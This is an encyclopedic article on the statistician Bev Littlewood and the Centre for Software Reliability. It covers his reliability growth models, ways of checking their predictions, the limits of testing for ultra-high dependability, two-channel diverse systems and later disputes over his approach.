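# Bev Littlewood: career and work of the founder of City University's Centre for Software Reliability

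## Training, career and the founding of the Centre for Software Reliability

Bev Littlewood is a British mathematician and statistician who has worked since the early 1970s on how to measure the reliability of software. In 1983 he founded the Centre for Software Reliability (CSR) at City University, London, and he directed it for twenty years. His profile page at City St George's, University of London (as City University is now called) describes a long-standing interest in how far probability and statistics can help people decide whether a critical system is safe enough to operate. Such systems include the computers that help to fly an airliner or shut down a nuclear reactor. A failure in their software can kill people, so someone must have grounds for judging it reliable enough before it is used.

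Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, recalls that by the 1980s Littlewood was bluntly questioning Airbus's sales talk about fly-by-wire, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Airbus put the probability of a catastrophic failure at one in a billion per flight. That number was originally a requirement, and Littlewood wanted to know exactly how anyone had shown that the aircraft met it.

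### Faults, failures and two ways of counting

A fault is a defect in a program, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that people see when some input triggers the fault. Suppose a programmer writes the software for a central-heating controller and forgets that some years have a 29 February. The fault is there from the day the controller is installed, but nobody notices anything for up to four years. The failure happens when 29 February arrives and the heating stays off.

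The number of faults is therefore a poor guide to reliability. A controller with ten faults like the leap-year one may give less trouble than one with a single fault that shows up every Monday. The household cares about how often the heating fails, and there are two common ways to express that.

The usual measure for a system that runs continuously is the failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of operation. A controller that fails on average once in four years has a failure rate of roughly one in 35,000 per hour. Other systems, such as smoke alarms, sit idle until they are needed. An alarm's hours of silence are little evidence that it will sound in a fire, so the natural measure is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails when called on. If an alarm stays silent in one fire out of every thousand, its pfd is one in a thousand. In a building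 that has a fire every fifty years, it would miss one fire every 50,000 years on average.

Both measures are also used for safety-critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, cite a failure rate below one per billion hours for some civil aircraft equipment, and use pfd for the protection systems of nuclear reactors. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, which helps explain why Littlewood asked Airbus his question.

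In *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000), Littlewood and Strigini explain why probability applies to software even though a program does the same thing every time it gets the same input. A program without faults will never fail, and one with faults will always fail in the same circumstances. But nobody knows which inputs will arrive next or where the remaining faults are, since known faults could be fixed. A failure caused by a missing leap-year date, for example, is predictable to someone who has spotted the omission but unexpected to everyone else. Probability is the ordinary way to express this uncertainty among the people who use and assess the program.

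The same paper explains why software is harder to vouch for than a pump or a valve. Physical parts wear out and break at random, and engineers have had a workable theory of that for decades. Software is pure design and doesn't wear out, so every failure results from someone's mistake in thinking. An assessor also can't infer much from similar cases, because a program that handles the input 10 correctly may still go wrong on 9, whereas a bridge that holds ten tonnes will hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini call this the problem of assurance and place it at the centre of their research.

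### From molecules to programs

Littlewood took his first degree in mathematics at Imperial College London in 1963 and a master's degree in statistics at the University of London in 1966. He joined City that year and has been a fellow of the Royal Statistical Society since then.

His earliest papers, written with J. L. Verrall, also at City, were about molecules rather than computers. The first two, both from 1970, concern RNA after irradiation. One calculates how many neighbouring units bond in pairs (dimers), and the other calculates what proportion of units take up water. Littlewood and Verrall (1972), in *Equilibrium distributions of polymers on sites which are linearly arrayed*, treated the problem more generally. They modelled a long molecule as a row of chemically active sites, where neighbouring sites link into groups of two or more that later break apart. They studied what mixture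 of groups the molecule settles into, given the rates of linking and decay.

A row of four sites shows what such an answer looks like. If only pairs are allowed, the row has five possible states: no pair, one pair in any of three positions, or two pairs. When pairs form and break at the same rate, the row spends equal time in each state in the long run, so it holds exactly one pair three-fifths of the time. If pairs form twice as fast as they break, each state's weight doubles for every pair it contains. The weights are then 1 for the empty row, 2 for each of the three states with one pair, and 4 for the full row. They total 11, so the row is full 4/11 of the time instead of 1/5.

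In 1973 Littlewood and Verrall published one more paper of this sort, on atoms that land at random along a row of points. That spring they presented their first paper on software, *A Bayesian Reliability Growth Model for Computer Software* (Littlewood and Verrall, 1973), at a symposium in New York, and they also published it that year in a journal of the Royal Statistical Society. The paper introduced what is now called the Littlewood-Verrall model. It used only how long a program ran between failures and repairs, and did not consider the program's internal structure.

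The abstract of the software paper gives no reason for Littlewood and Verrall's change of subject, and neither do the biographies published by his university and the IEEE Computer Society. The mathematics may have made the change easier, though this is a guess, since molecules and programs both pose problems about events that happen at random moments and at rates that depend on what has happened so far. Littlewood and Verrall continued to work together on software for a while, with further joint papers in 1974 and 1981.

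Littlewood received his doctorate in statistics and computer science from City in 1978, five years after he began publishing on software. He spent 1980–81 as a visiting associate professor at George Washington University in Washington, DC, and the visit seems to have led to some lasting collaborations. In the early 1980s, he and Ariela Sofer, of George Washington's operations research department, reported to NASA on how to repair one of the earliest software reliability models. The title page of their report, *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, gives Littlewood's address as City's mathematics department.

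City made Littlewood professor of software engineering in 1985, an unusual title for someone trained in mathematics and statistics. He remained close to statisticians. Abdel-Ghaly's 1986 doctoral thesis, *Analysis of Predictive Quality of Software Reliability Models*, was on Littlewood's subject and was submitted to the statistics side of City's mathematics department. Abdel-Ghaly also published a paper with Littlewood on competing predictions that year. Littlewood held the full chair until 2011 and then a half-time, research-only professorship until 2018, when he became emeritus. He continued to publish papers until at least 2022.

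### The centre

City and the Centre for Software Reliability both say the centre was founded in 1983. The centre says it was first housed in what was then the School of Informatics.

Newcastle University has an independent sister centre with the same name, where the computer scientist Tom Anderson was a leading member. The two centres had many dealings with each other. Anderson edited a 1985 book on resilient computing to which Littlewood contributed the chapter on predicting software reliability, and both men helped edit a special journal issue on software safety in 1994. The Newcastle centre also ran the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British network of engineers, academics, regulators and tool suppliers, and Littlewood wrote for its newsletter. EEJournal (2017) reported the club's move from Newcastle to York, at about the time of its 25th annual seminar.

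Grants, contracts and consulting have funded CSR. Its research funding has totalled millions of pounds, about half of it from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the public body that funds engineering research in British universities, and the rest from industry, charities and government organisations in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Littlewood was principal investigator on nearly forty projects, including several European projects that each involved a number of universities and firms.

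The centre worked with British electronics, aerospace and computer companies on an early project funded by the Alvey programme, a British government scheme of the 1980s for research in information technology. According to the Centre for Software Reliability's *Software Reliability Modelling* summary, the project had two overlapping stages. City worked alone on the first, which began in 1985. For the second, from 1986 to 1990, the centre received £750,000 and had eight partners: GEC, GEC Software, British Aerospace, Logica, ICL, the National Centre of Systems Reliability, Trent Polytechnic and the University of Newcastle upon Tyne.

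The project dealt with reliability growth models, statistical models that predict a program's future failures from the times of its past ones, while programmers are still finding and fixing faults. Researchers had published many of these models by the mid-1980s, but a company assessing a program could not tell beforehand which would suit its data, so it had little reason to trust any of them. CSR developed diagnostic checks that let users fit several models to the same failure record, see which had been predicting well on it, and rely on those. The centre itself then considered the problem largely solved, since users could generally get predictions and know that they were accurate.

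Christopher McCollin took part in the work from Nottingham Polytechnic (formerly Trent Polytechnic) and was secretary to the meetings of the group that gathered the data. *Analysis Methods for Software Reliability Data* (McCollin, 1993) describes a large project, with numbered task areas for developing models, trying out rival statistical methods, and collecting failure records in a shared database. Before he could analyse the main data set in his thesis, he had to find out which entries were corrupt and which nobody had ever collected. Any statistical study of software failures depends on people in industry recording them properly, and those people often had other work to do.

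Littlewood directed CSR until 2003, when he entered what his university calls semi-retirement. Lorenzo Strigini, an electronic engineer who joined from Italy's National Research Council in Pisa in 1995, was director by 2014 and still held the post in City, University of London's *Staff* list for the centre, which lists Littlewood as an emeritus professor. Strigini is among Littlewood's most frequent co-authors. Robin Bloomfield, another professor at the centre, was a founding partner of Adelard, a consultancy that specialises in safety cases, the documented arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. City, University of London's *Reducing risk in computer-based systems by using a "claims, arguments evidence" framework*, prepared for the 2021 round of Britain's national assessment of university research, names ten people behind one strand of CSR's work between 2000 and 2017. The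 ten include Littlewood, Strigini and Bloomfield. Peter Bishop, Peter Popov, Andrey Povyakalo and David Wright, who all wrote papers with Littlewood, are also on the list.

The centre's work extended beyond software reliability fairly soon. At first its members studied almost only how to measure, predict and give assurance of the reliability of software. In 1993 and 1994 Littlewood and several colleagues were already asking whether they could measure a computer's security in operation much as they measured its reliability, with attackers in place of chance inputs. From the early 1990s the centre also joined projects on organisations in which people and computers work together. One of these studied computer aids for reading breast-cancer scans. According to the Centre for Software Reliability's *Research* overview, such aids can lead people into errors they would not have made unaided, and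 the study found previously unreported patterns of behaviour.

This direction made sense because patients and passengers are harmed when a whole system fails, whether the cause is a software fault, a tired operator or an intruder. In 2000 Littlewood and Strigini listed as their first research priority a shift from the reliability of software alone to measures that are meaningful to users of complete systems. CSR's more recent subjects include self-driving vehicles, power and telecommunications networks, and blockchains. As in the work of 1983, the researchers prefer numerical measures and ask how much confidence those measures deserve.

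### Honours and professional roles

Littlewood's main award was the IEEE Computer Society's Harlan D. Mills Award, which he received in 2007. According to the society's *Harlan D. Mills Award* page, the $3,000 prize is for sustained contributions to software engineering through the use of sound theory. The society cited Littlewood for applying "rigorous probabilistic and statistical techniques" to the assessment of software, and mentioned dependable systems in particular. City's version of the citation omits the words about assessment, although Littlewood spent his career assessing systems rather than building them. In the 1980s he had been a consultant to Mills's department at IBM, where he advised on the statistics behind Cleanroom, an approach to developing and evaluating software.

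He gained his chartered titles fairly late, and they reflect the two halves of his training. He became a Chartered Statistician through the Royal Statistical Society in 1993, then a Chartered Engineer in 1994 and a Chartered IT Professional in 2008, both through the British Computer Society.

He has served three terms as an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, a leading journal in the field, and has sat on the boards of several other journals. From 1992 to 1994 he was the only member from outside the United States on the US National Research Council's panel on statistical methods in software engineering. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Bev Littlewood* profile, he was also a member of Britain's Nuclear Safety Advisory Committee from 1990 to 2005. He served on the committee for the IEEE's John von Neumann Award from 2007 to 2009 and later on the committee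 for the Mills award.

Neither Littlewood's university profile nor the Centre for Software Reliability's *News* lists a later award to him. The more recent prizes and fellowships in *News* all went to colleagues. He was still being invited to speak ten years after he gave up the directorship. In September 2013 he gave the opening keynote at a workshop in York, on the chance that two software-based systems doing the same job both fail, and in May 2014 he spoke about software fault tolerance at Rolls-Royce's Global Software Forum.

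## Statistical models tested against records of software failures

For roughly his first twenty years in software, Littlewood worked mainly on the practical problem of predicting how long a program will run before it next fails, given the times between its failures so far. After each failure, programmers repair the fault and run the program again.

Software reliability has to be expressed as a probability, because nobody knows which inputs will arrive or which of them will trigger a fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that when engineers call software failures "systematic", the word describes only how a fault produces a failure once an input triggers it.

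Littlewood explains in *Evaluation of Software Dependability* (1996) that repairs add more uncertainty. A fix may not work, or may introduce a new fault. Even after a successful fix, the programmer doesn't know how often the fault would have caused failures, and so can't say how much the program has improved. The earliest models left out this uncertainty.

### Equal faults and unequal faults

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the first reliability growth models in 1972. They assumed that a program starts with N faults, that each fault adds the same amount φ to the failure rate, and that programmers remove a fault perfectly as soon as it causes a failure. Before the i-th failure, i − 1 faults have been removed, so the failure rate is (N − i + 1)φ.

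A hypothetical program with 20 faults that each add 0.01 failures per hour starts with a failure rate of 0.2 per hour, or one failure every five hours on average. Fixing ten faults halves the rate, and fixing the other ten brings it to zero. In practice nobody knows the number of faults, N, or the rate each one adds, φ, so the user estimates both from the failure times, usually by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed times most probable.

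Littlewood objected to the Jelinski-Moranda model's assumption that every fix lowers the failure rate by the same amount. Suppose a program has two faults, one that causes a failure every 10 hours on average and another that causes one every 1,000 hours. The first has a 99% chance of causing a failure before the second does, and removing it cuts the failure rate by 99%. Under the model, each fix would account for half the improvement. Faults that cause more failures tend to show up earlier, so successive fixes tend to help less and less.

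In his 1980 paper *What makes a reliable program: few bugs, or a small failure rate?*, Littlewood argued for a small failure rate. In the same example, the first fix removes only half the program's faults but prevents almost all its failures.

The number of remaining faults is also hard to estimate. In the Jelinski-Moranda model, the failure rate falls in a straight line as faults are fixed, reaching zero at N, the initial number of faults. The data come from the early part of the line, so a small error in its slope can greatly change the estimate of N. Littlewood and Sofer found examples of this problem in failure records collected by John Musa of Bell Labs. On one system, from the 25th failure onwards, the estimated number of remaining faults was repeatedly zero, yet the program kept failing. On another, reliability showed no overall improvement over the first 150 failures, and the best-fitting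 value of N was infinite.

Littlewood and Sofer first put much of the blame on maximum likelihood. Their Bayesian version started from a spread of possible values for the initial failure rate and the size of each step, and updated it as failures came in. In their report to NASA, it predicted better than the original on every record they compared, but in the later journal article they described it as only sometimes an improvement. Both versions tended to be too optimistic, probably because both assumed that every fault contributed equally to the failure rate, which a better method of estimation could not correct.

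### Deriving the Littlewood-Verrall model

Littlewood and Verrall's 1973 model instead treats the failure rate after each repair as an unknown quantity, without counting faults. In the model, this rate tends to fall, though any single repair may raise it.

The derivation begins with the running time before the i-th failure. Suppose for a moment that an assessor knows the failure rate λ during that time. The time to failure then has an exponential distribution, and the chance of running t hours without failure is

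e^(−λt).

Nobody does know λ, so the model gives it a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. Its density is

ψ(i)^α λ^(α−1) e^(−ψ(i)λ) / Γ(α).

Here Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability equal to one. The shape α controls how widely λ varies relative to its average, which is α/ψ(i). If fixes tend to help, ψ(i) grows with i and the average failure rate falls.

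The last step averages the first expression over all possible values of λ. Multiplying the two expressions and collecting the exponents gives

[ψ(i)^α / Γ(α)] × ∫ λ^(α−1) e^(−(ψ(i)+t)λ) dλ,

with the integral running from zero to infinity. The integral equals Γ(α)/(ψ(i)+t)^α. The constants Γ(α) cancel, and the chance of running t hours without failure is

(ψ(i) / (ψ(i) + t))^α.

This is a Pareto distribution, which allows for occasional very long runs. Users choose the form of ψ(i). Abdel-Ghaly used a straight line and estimated its intercept and slope, along with α, from the failure record. The estimated slope can be negative, which means the program is getting worse.

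In an invented example, α = 2 and ψ(i) = 10 + 5i, with time in hours. Before the first failure, ψ is 15, so the chance of 20 failure-free hours is (15/35)², or about 18%. Before the tenth failure, ψ is 60, and the chance rises to (60/80)², or about 56%.

Uncertainty about λ raises the chance of 20 failure-free hours. Before the first failure, the average rate is 2/15 per hour. If the assessor knew that this was the exact rate, the chance would be only about 7%. It is 18% because the true rate may be well below average. The example also allows for bad repairs, with a 39% chance that the failure rate is higher after the first fix than before it.

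In *How to Measure Software Reliability, and How Not To*, Littlewood (1978) discussed which measures to report. By 1979 he advised against quoting a mean time to failure unless one was certain that it existed. If there is any chance that a program is now free of faults, it may never fail, so the mean is infinite. The mean under the Littlewood-Verrall model is also infinite whenever α is 1 or less.

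Even a finite mean can mislead. In the invented example, the program has a 50% chance of failing within about 6.2 hours, but the mean time to the first failure is 15 hours because a few very long runs pull it up. Littlewood preferred failure rates and percentiles, such as the median time to failure.

His 1981 model kept the fixed number of faults from Jelinski-Moranda but gave each fault its own unknown rate, drawn from a gamma distribution with shape α and a second parameter β. A fault that has not caused a failure after τ hours of running has an average rate of α/(β + τ). With α = 1 and β = 100 hours, for example, that average falls from 0.01 per hour at the start to 0.0025 after 300 hours. Removing a fault that took longer to appear is therefore likely to improve reliability less.

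### Comparing predictions with what happened

Researchers had mostly compared the rival models by arguing about their assumptions. *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions* (Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood, 1986) instead compared the models' predictions with later failures. The Alvey programme partly funded this line of work.

The fullest account of the comparisons is in Abdel-Ghaly's thesis, which Littlewood supervised. Abdel-Ghaly tested ten models on 18 data sets of times between failures. He also adapted eight of the models to records that give only the number of failures in each period, and tested them on 11 data sets of that kind. For example, with one of Musa's systems, which had 136 recorded failures, he used the first 35 failures to predict the 36th, then the first 36 to predict the 37th, and so on, so that every prediction used only what a user would have known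 at the time.

Such predictions are hard to judge because each one is a whole probability distribution, which can be compared with only one observed failure time. The u-plot addresses this by pooling many predictions. For each failure, the user calculates u, the predicted probability that the failure would occur by the time it actually did. In the invented example above, the model gave an 18% chance of no failure in the first 20 hours. If the program failed at exactly 20 hours, u would be 0.82.

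If the predictions are right, the values of u should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth of them below 0.1 and half below 0.5. The u-plot shows the proportion of values that fall below each level, next to the diagonal line that an even spread would give. Too many small values push the plot above the line, which means that failures came sooner than predicted and the model was too optimistic. A plot below the line means that the model was too pessimistic.

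For Musa's system, the Jelinski-Moranda plot lay entirely above the line and the Littlewood-Verrall plot lay almost entirely below it. A cautious user could therefore have preferred Littlewood-Verrall, which was unlikely to overstate the program's reliability.

A u-plot can miss errors that change over time, since early pessimism and later optimism may cancel out. Abdel-Ghaly used a second plot, the y-plot, to look for such trends. On the same data, up to about the 90th failure, 24 of the 55 values of u for Jelinski-Moranda were above 0.5, close to half. After that, only 10 of 46 were. The model's predictions became more optimistic as debugging went on, as one would expect if it overestimated how much late fixes improved reliability.

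To rank the models overall, he used the prequential likelihood, a measure devised by the statistician Philip Dawid. It multiplies the probability densities that a model gave to each failure time before the failure happened. A model scores well if it gave high density to the actual failure times, so the measure penalises predictions that are biased or fluctuate without good reason. The table gives results for five of the ten models on Musa's system.

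| Model | Largest gap in u-plot | Variability of predicted medians | Rank by prequential likelihood |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Littlewood (1981 model) | 0.08 | 4.1 | 1 |
| Weibull | 0.07 | 7.4 | 3 |
| Littlewood-Verrall | 0.14 | 3.0 | 6 |
| Jelinski-Moranda | 0.19 | 9.6 | 9 |
| Bayesian Jelinski-Moranda | 0.17 | 8.6 | 10 |

The Weibull model, which was new in the thesis, had the smallest gap, but its predictions were more erratic than those of Littlewood's 1981 model, and it ranked lower. Over the 101 predictions, the 1981 model gave the actual sequence of failure times a density about 7,000 times higher than the Jelinski-Moranda model did.

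Abdel-Ghaly concluded that no model, including Littlewood's, was a universal "best buy", and advised users to try many models and keep those that had been predicting well on their own data. He had stronger evidence against the assumption that all faults are the same size. The Jelinski-Moranda family did worse than other models by every test on most data sets, and he cited experiments by Nagel and Skrivan at Boeing that also pointed to faults of different sizes.

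### Recalibration

The u-plot can also help to correct a model. Suppose that failures to which a model gave a 10% chance have happened 25% of the time. If the model's errors have been steady, a user can reasonably read its next "10%" as 25%. The u-plot of past predictions supplies this correction and those for every other level.

Littlewood published early work on recalibration with Peter Keiller in 1984, and a fuller method with Sarah Brocklehurst, P. Y. Chan and John Snell in 1990. *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* (Littlewood, 2025), a message to a system safety mailing list, describes the idea as "particularly neat". Recalibration depends on the bias staying much the same from one prediction to the next, which is one reason to check for trends first. It also does little for a model whose predictions are right on average but fluctuate erratically.

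In 1996 Littlewood shared the centre's favourable view of fitting several models, checking them and recalibrating them where needed, though he still thought no single model could be relied on. He later stopped working on new growth models, and by 2025 he was calling their production a "cottage industry" that had brought only very minor gains in accuracy.

### Where failure records fall short

*Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025), a post by the software researcher Derek Jones on the blog The Shape of Code, is much more pessimistic. After reading the research papers, Jones found no model good enough to estimate the chance of meeting a fault in an hour's operation. On the mailing list he added that he had found no paper that compared the predicted time to the next fault with the actual time. Littlewood replied by citing the 1986 and 1990 papers, which do make that comparison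 but don't provide the model Jones was looking for in his post, one that people can trust in general. Littlewood agreed that researchers still publish too little failure data.

Another of Jones's objections is harder to answer. Much of the data comes from testing, where testers try to find as many faults as they can at low cost, and this may be nothing like the way customers ordinarily use the software. A model can therefore predict the next failure in testing very well and still be wrong about failures in use. The u-plot cannot reveal this problem if all its data come from testing. Littlewood himself had written in 1996 that whether test inputs represent real use becomes a serious question when the required reliability is very high.

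Abdel-Ghaly cautioned that a model might describe a program's current reliability well and still give a poor estimate of how much more debugging it needs to reach a reliability target. A manager deciding when to release a product may care more about that estimate.

In the 1970s Littlewood also worked on models that use a program's structure. They describe how control passes between modules, each with its own failure rate, and allow for failures during the transfer. If the modules have failure records from earlier products, an engineer can estimate the reliability of a new system before anyone builds it. The estimate still depends on those past failures, and on the modules running under similar conditions in the new system.

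All these methods need failure data. A system that must almost never fail should produce very little, and if a program has never failed, there are no times between failures to fit a model to. Its assessor has to reason from how long it has run without failing, and for very demanding reliability targets the running time needed soon becomes impractical.

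## Mathematical arguments about what testing and diversity can show

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how impractical this was for requirements that already existed. These included the billion-hour rule for civil aircraft, or 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and a limit of 10⁻¹² failures per hour for one processor on urban trains.

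They did not think the aviation figure absurd. If one system on each of 1,000 aircraft just meets it, the fleet still has about a one in ten chance of a catastrophic failure from that system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. The rule, as they quoted it, left out software faults. But they argued that if the figure came from an analysis of the risk to the aircraft, it had to cover every cause of failure, including design mistakes.

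### How long a failure-free test has to be

If a program has a pfd of 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 10,000 demands on average, its chance of handling n demands in a row without failing is (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ, which falls to 1% at about n = 46,000. The chance is even lower if the pfd is higher. After 46,000 demands without failure, an assessor who began by treating all values of the pfd as equally likely can therefore be 99% confident that it is below 10⁻⁴. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives this figure, along with 4,600 demands for a pfd of 10⁻³. Showing that the pfd is ten times lower takes about ten times as many demands.

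If a continuously running system has a constant failure rate λ, its chance of running for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). That chance falls to 1% when λt is about 4.6, so 99% confidence in a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour requires about 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or 525,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would need 525 years.

The 1993 paper also looks at the problem from the other end, starting from how long a program has already run. Take an assessor who at first finds every failure rate equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, the assessor's belief about λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging over this belief, as in the Littlewood-Verrall model, gives the chance of surviving a further t hours:

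t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000, a 10% chance of another 9,000, and about a one-in-a-million chance of another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini conceded that such complete ignorance was unrealistic, since an assessor usually knows something about how a program was built. So they worked out what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to conclude, from a test of only 1,000 hours, that a program had an even chance of lasting a million more. In one of their examples, the assessor had to give the program a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began, so the test itself added very little confidence.

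### Other grounds for belief

Strong prior belief needs justification, and Littlewood and Strigini examined the justifications engineers usually offer. Reliability growth modelling brings diminishing returns. On one command-and-control system, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. The big faults tend to show up early, and the remaining ones are harder to find and improve reliability less when removed. In records from some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. Because a bad repair can make a program much worse, a cautious assessor counts only the failure-free time since the last change.

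A company's past success with a development method is only weak evidence that its next system will meet an ultra-high reliability requirement. If the method has produced n systems and all of them met such requirements, then, assuming no prior knowledge of its success rate, the probability that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of missing the target. Even this estimate is probably generous, because there was little numerical evidence that any method had achieved such reliability, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure how similar two software projects are, such as an automatic landing system and a fly-by-wire system.

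A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification can contain errors, though Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce them. Even a correct proof applies only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong about the real world.

An assessor can start from the belief that a good development record supports and update it with the test results. The result is better than either kind of evidence gives alone, but not dramatically so. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method then available could validate ultra-high reliability in complex software. Even a team that achieved it wouldn't know until the product had been in use for a very long time. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published a similar conclusion the same year.

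One solution was to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let anyone assume a probability of failure on demand lower than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software, so a plant that required more protection also needed separate safety systems.

### Why two versions fail together

Design diversity is attractive because two programs that each had a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³ and failed independently would together have a pfd of 10⁻⁶, far below what a feasible test could show directly. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee showed that programs written by separate teams can still fail together more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that use different methods.

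Their explanation is that some demands are harder than others to program for. Let θA(x) be the chance that a team using method A produces a program that fails on demand x, and θB(x) the same for method B. The teams work separately, so the chance that both programs fail on x is θA(x) × θB(x). Nobody knows which demand will come next, so this has to be averaged over all of them. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which gives

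P(both fail) = pfdA × pfdB + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. For example, a hypothetical system might meet only two demands, equally often.

| | Method A | Method B, same weak spot | Method B, opposite weak spot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chance of failing on demand 1 | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Chance of failing on demand 2 | 9% | 9% | 1% |
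| Average (pfd) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that A and B both fail | – | 0.41% | 0.09% |

If the two programs failed independently, both would fail together 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, of the time. If they have the same weak spot, both fail on 0.01% of occurrences of demand 1 and 0.81% of occurrences of demand 2, an average of 0.41%. The covariance is the difference, 0.16 percentage points. If they have opposite weak spots, the covariance is minus 0.16 points, and they fail together less often than independent programs would.

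*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* says that negative covariance seems unlikely in practice, but points out that Eckhardt and Lee's result is then the worst case, so different methods should help, or at least do no harm. But the formula describes an average over all the programs the teams might have written. An assessor has one actual pair, and measuring how often those two programs fail together takes as much testing as measuring the reliability of the whole system, which was the original difficulty.

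Manufacturers have disagreed about whether diversity is worthwhile. Littlewood and colleagues recount that Airbus used diverse software on the A320, A330 and A340, although certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

### A second channel that may be perfect

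Littlewood found a way to avoid the covariance for one kind of system and developed it with John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International in California. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012), they consider a protection system with two channels, either of which can make the plant safe. Channel A is complex and presumably has faults, while channel B is simple enough that it may have none, like the hard-wired backup to the software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They call B "perfect" if it would never fail dangerously, however long it ran.

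The system fails only if both channels fail, which can't happen if B is perfect. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. The chance of a system failure is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect. B's imperfection is a fixed property of the program and doesn't depend on which demand has arrived, so it gives no clue to whether A will fail this time. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

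system pfd ≤ pfdA × P(B is imperfect).

If A has a pfd of 10⁻³ and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system's pfd is at most 10⁻⁵.

The argument assumes that the channels share almost no machinery and that the engineers have correctly identified which failures are dangerous. It also treats both probabilities as known, but in practice an assessor has only beliefs about them. Those beliefs may be linked, because a failure of A during testing might suggest that the engineers misunderstood what both channels were supposed to do.

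Such a link can change the bound considerably. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the engineers understood the requirements. If they did, A's pfd is 10⁻⁴ and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. If they did not, the figures are 10⁻² and 50%. The correct method is to multiply the two figures in each case and then average the products, which gives a bound of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Averaging each figure separately and then multiplying gives about 6 × 10⁻⁵, about an eighth of the correct figure.

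Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by assigning a probability C to a mistake common to both channels, and assuming that the system always fails if there is one. The bound becomes roughly C + pfdA × P(B is imperfect). They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible and conservative value for C. That doubles the bound in the earlier example to 2 × 10⁻⁵, and with this value of C, improving the individual channels can't bring the bound below 10⁻⁵.

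In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) later derived more cautious bounds that use an assessor's beliefs about each channel separately, without needing to know how those beliefs are linked. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose pfd is extremely small but may not be zero.

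*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* describes how the probability of perfection is also useful for a single program with a long life ahead of it. Under the 1993 formula, the chance of running for a further t hours without failing falls towards zero as t grows. But if an assessor has good grounds for being 90% sure that a program is perfect, there is at least a 90% chance that it will never fail, however long it runs, though such grounds are hard to find.

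### Disputes over the numbers

Some engineers reject this probabilistic approach. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Littlewood (2015) answered one of them, the consultant Nick Tudor, on a system safety mailing list. Tudor had written that software either works in its context of use or it doesn't, and that talk of its reliability was costing industry and taxpayers money. Littlewood replied, as he had for decades, that the uncertainty is about which inputs the software will receive. Looking back on the 1993 paper in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that other practitioners they respected thought demanding probabilities for design faults wasted resources and encouraged self-delusion.

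Others took the 1993 paper as support for the way aviation already worked. The industry's guidelines, DO-178B, set out good development practice without requiring a figure for software failures. These readers argued that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, the guidelines were right not to require it. Littlewood and Strigini had meant the paper as a criticism, because they thought regulators required a very low probability of failure, admitted that nobody could prove it, and then accepted an insufficient method instead. In 2011 they replied to both groups that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another still has to argue that it leads to fewer accidents, which is a question about probability.

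The most detailed attack came from Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They objected that the figure of 46,000 demands assumes a program has the same chance of failing every time it runs. Their best example is a program that adds one to a counter on each run and goes wrong when the counter passes 65,535. It would pass a test of 46,000 demands and then be certain to fail on run 65,536. They preferred mathematical proof, backed by testing, and more care over requirements. They also said that in nearly thirty years no airliner had been lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B failed to implement its requirements correctly. By their account, the software in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe.

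Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, agreed that the assumption doesn't always hold. They defended it for reactor protection systems, where a year may pass between demands, and said that methods for programs with memory had been public since at least 1997. They noted that citing the airliners' thirty years of good service is itself a loose statistical argument. To make it properly, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most of these systems had achieved 10⁻⁹ and that following the guidelines was the reason. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that Daniels and Tudor's examples didn't meet the conditions for using the model.

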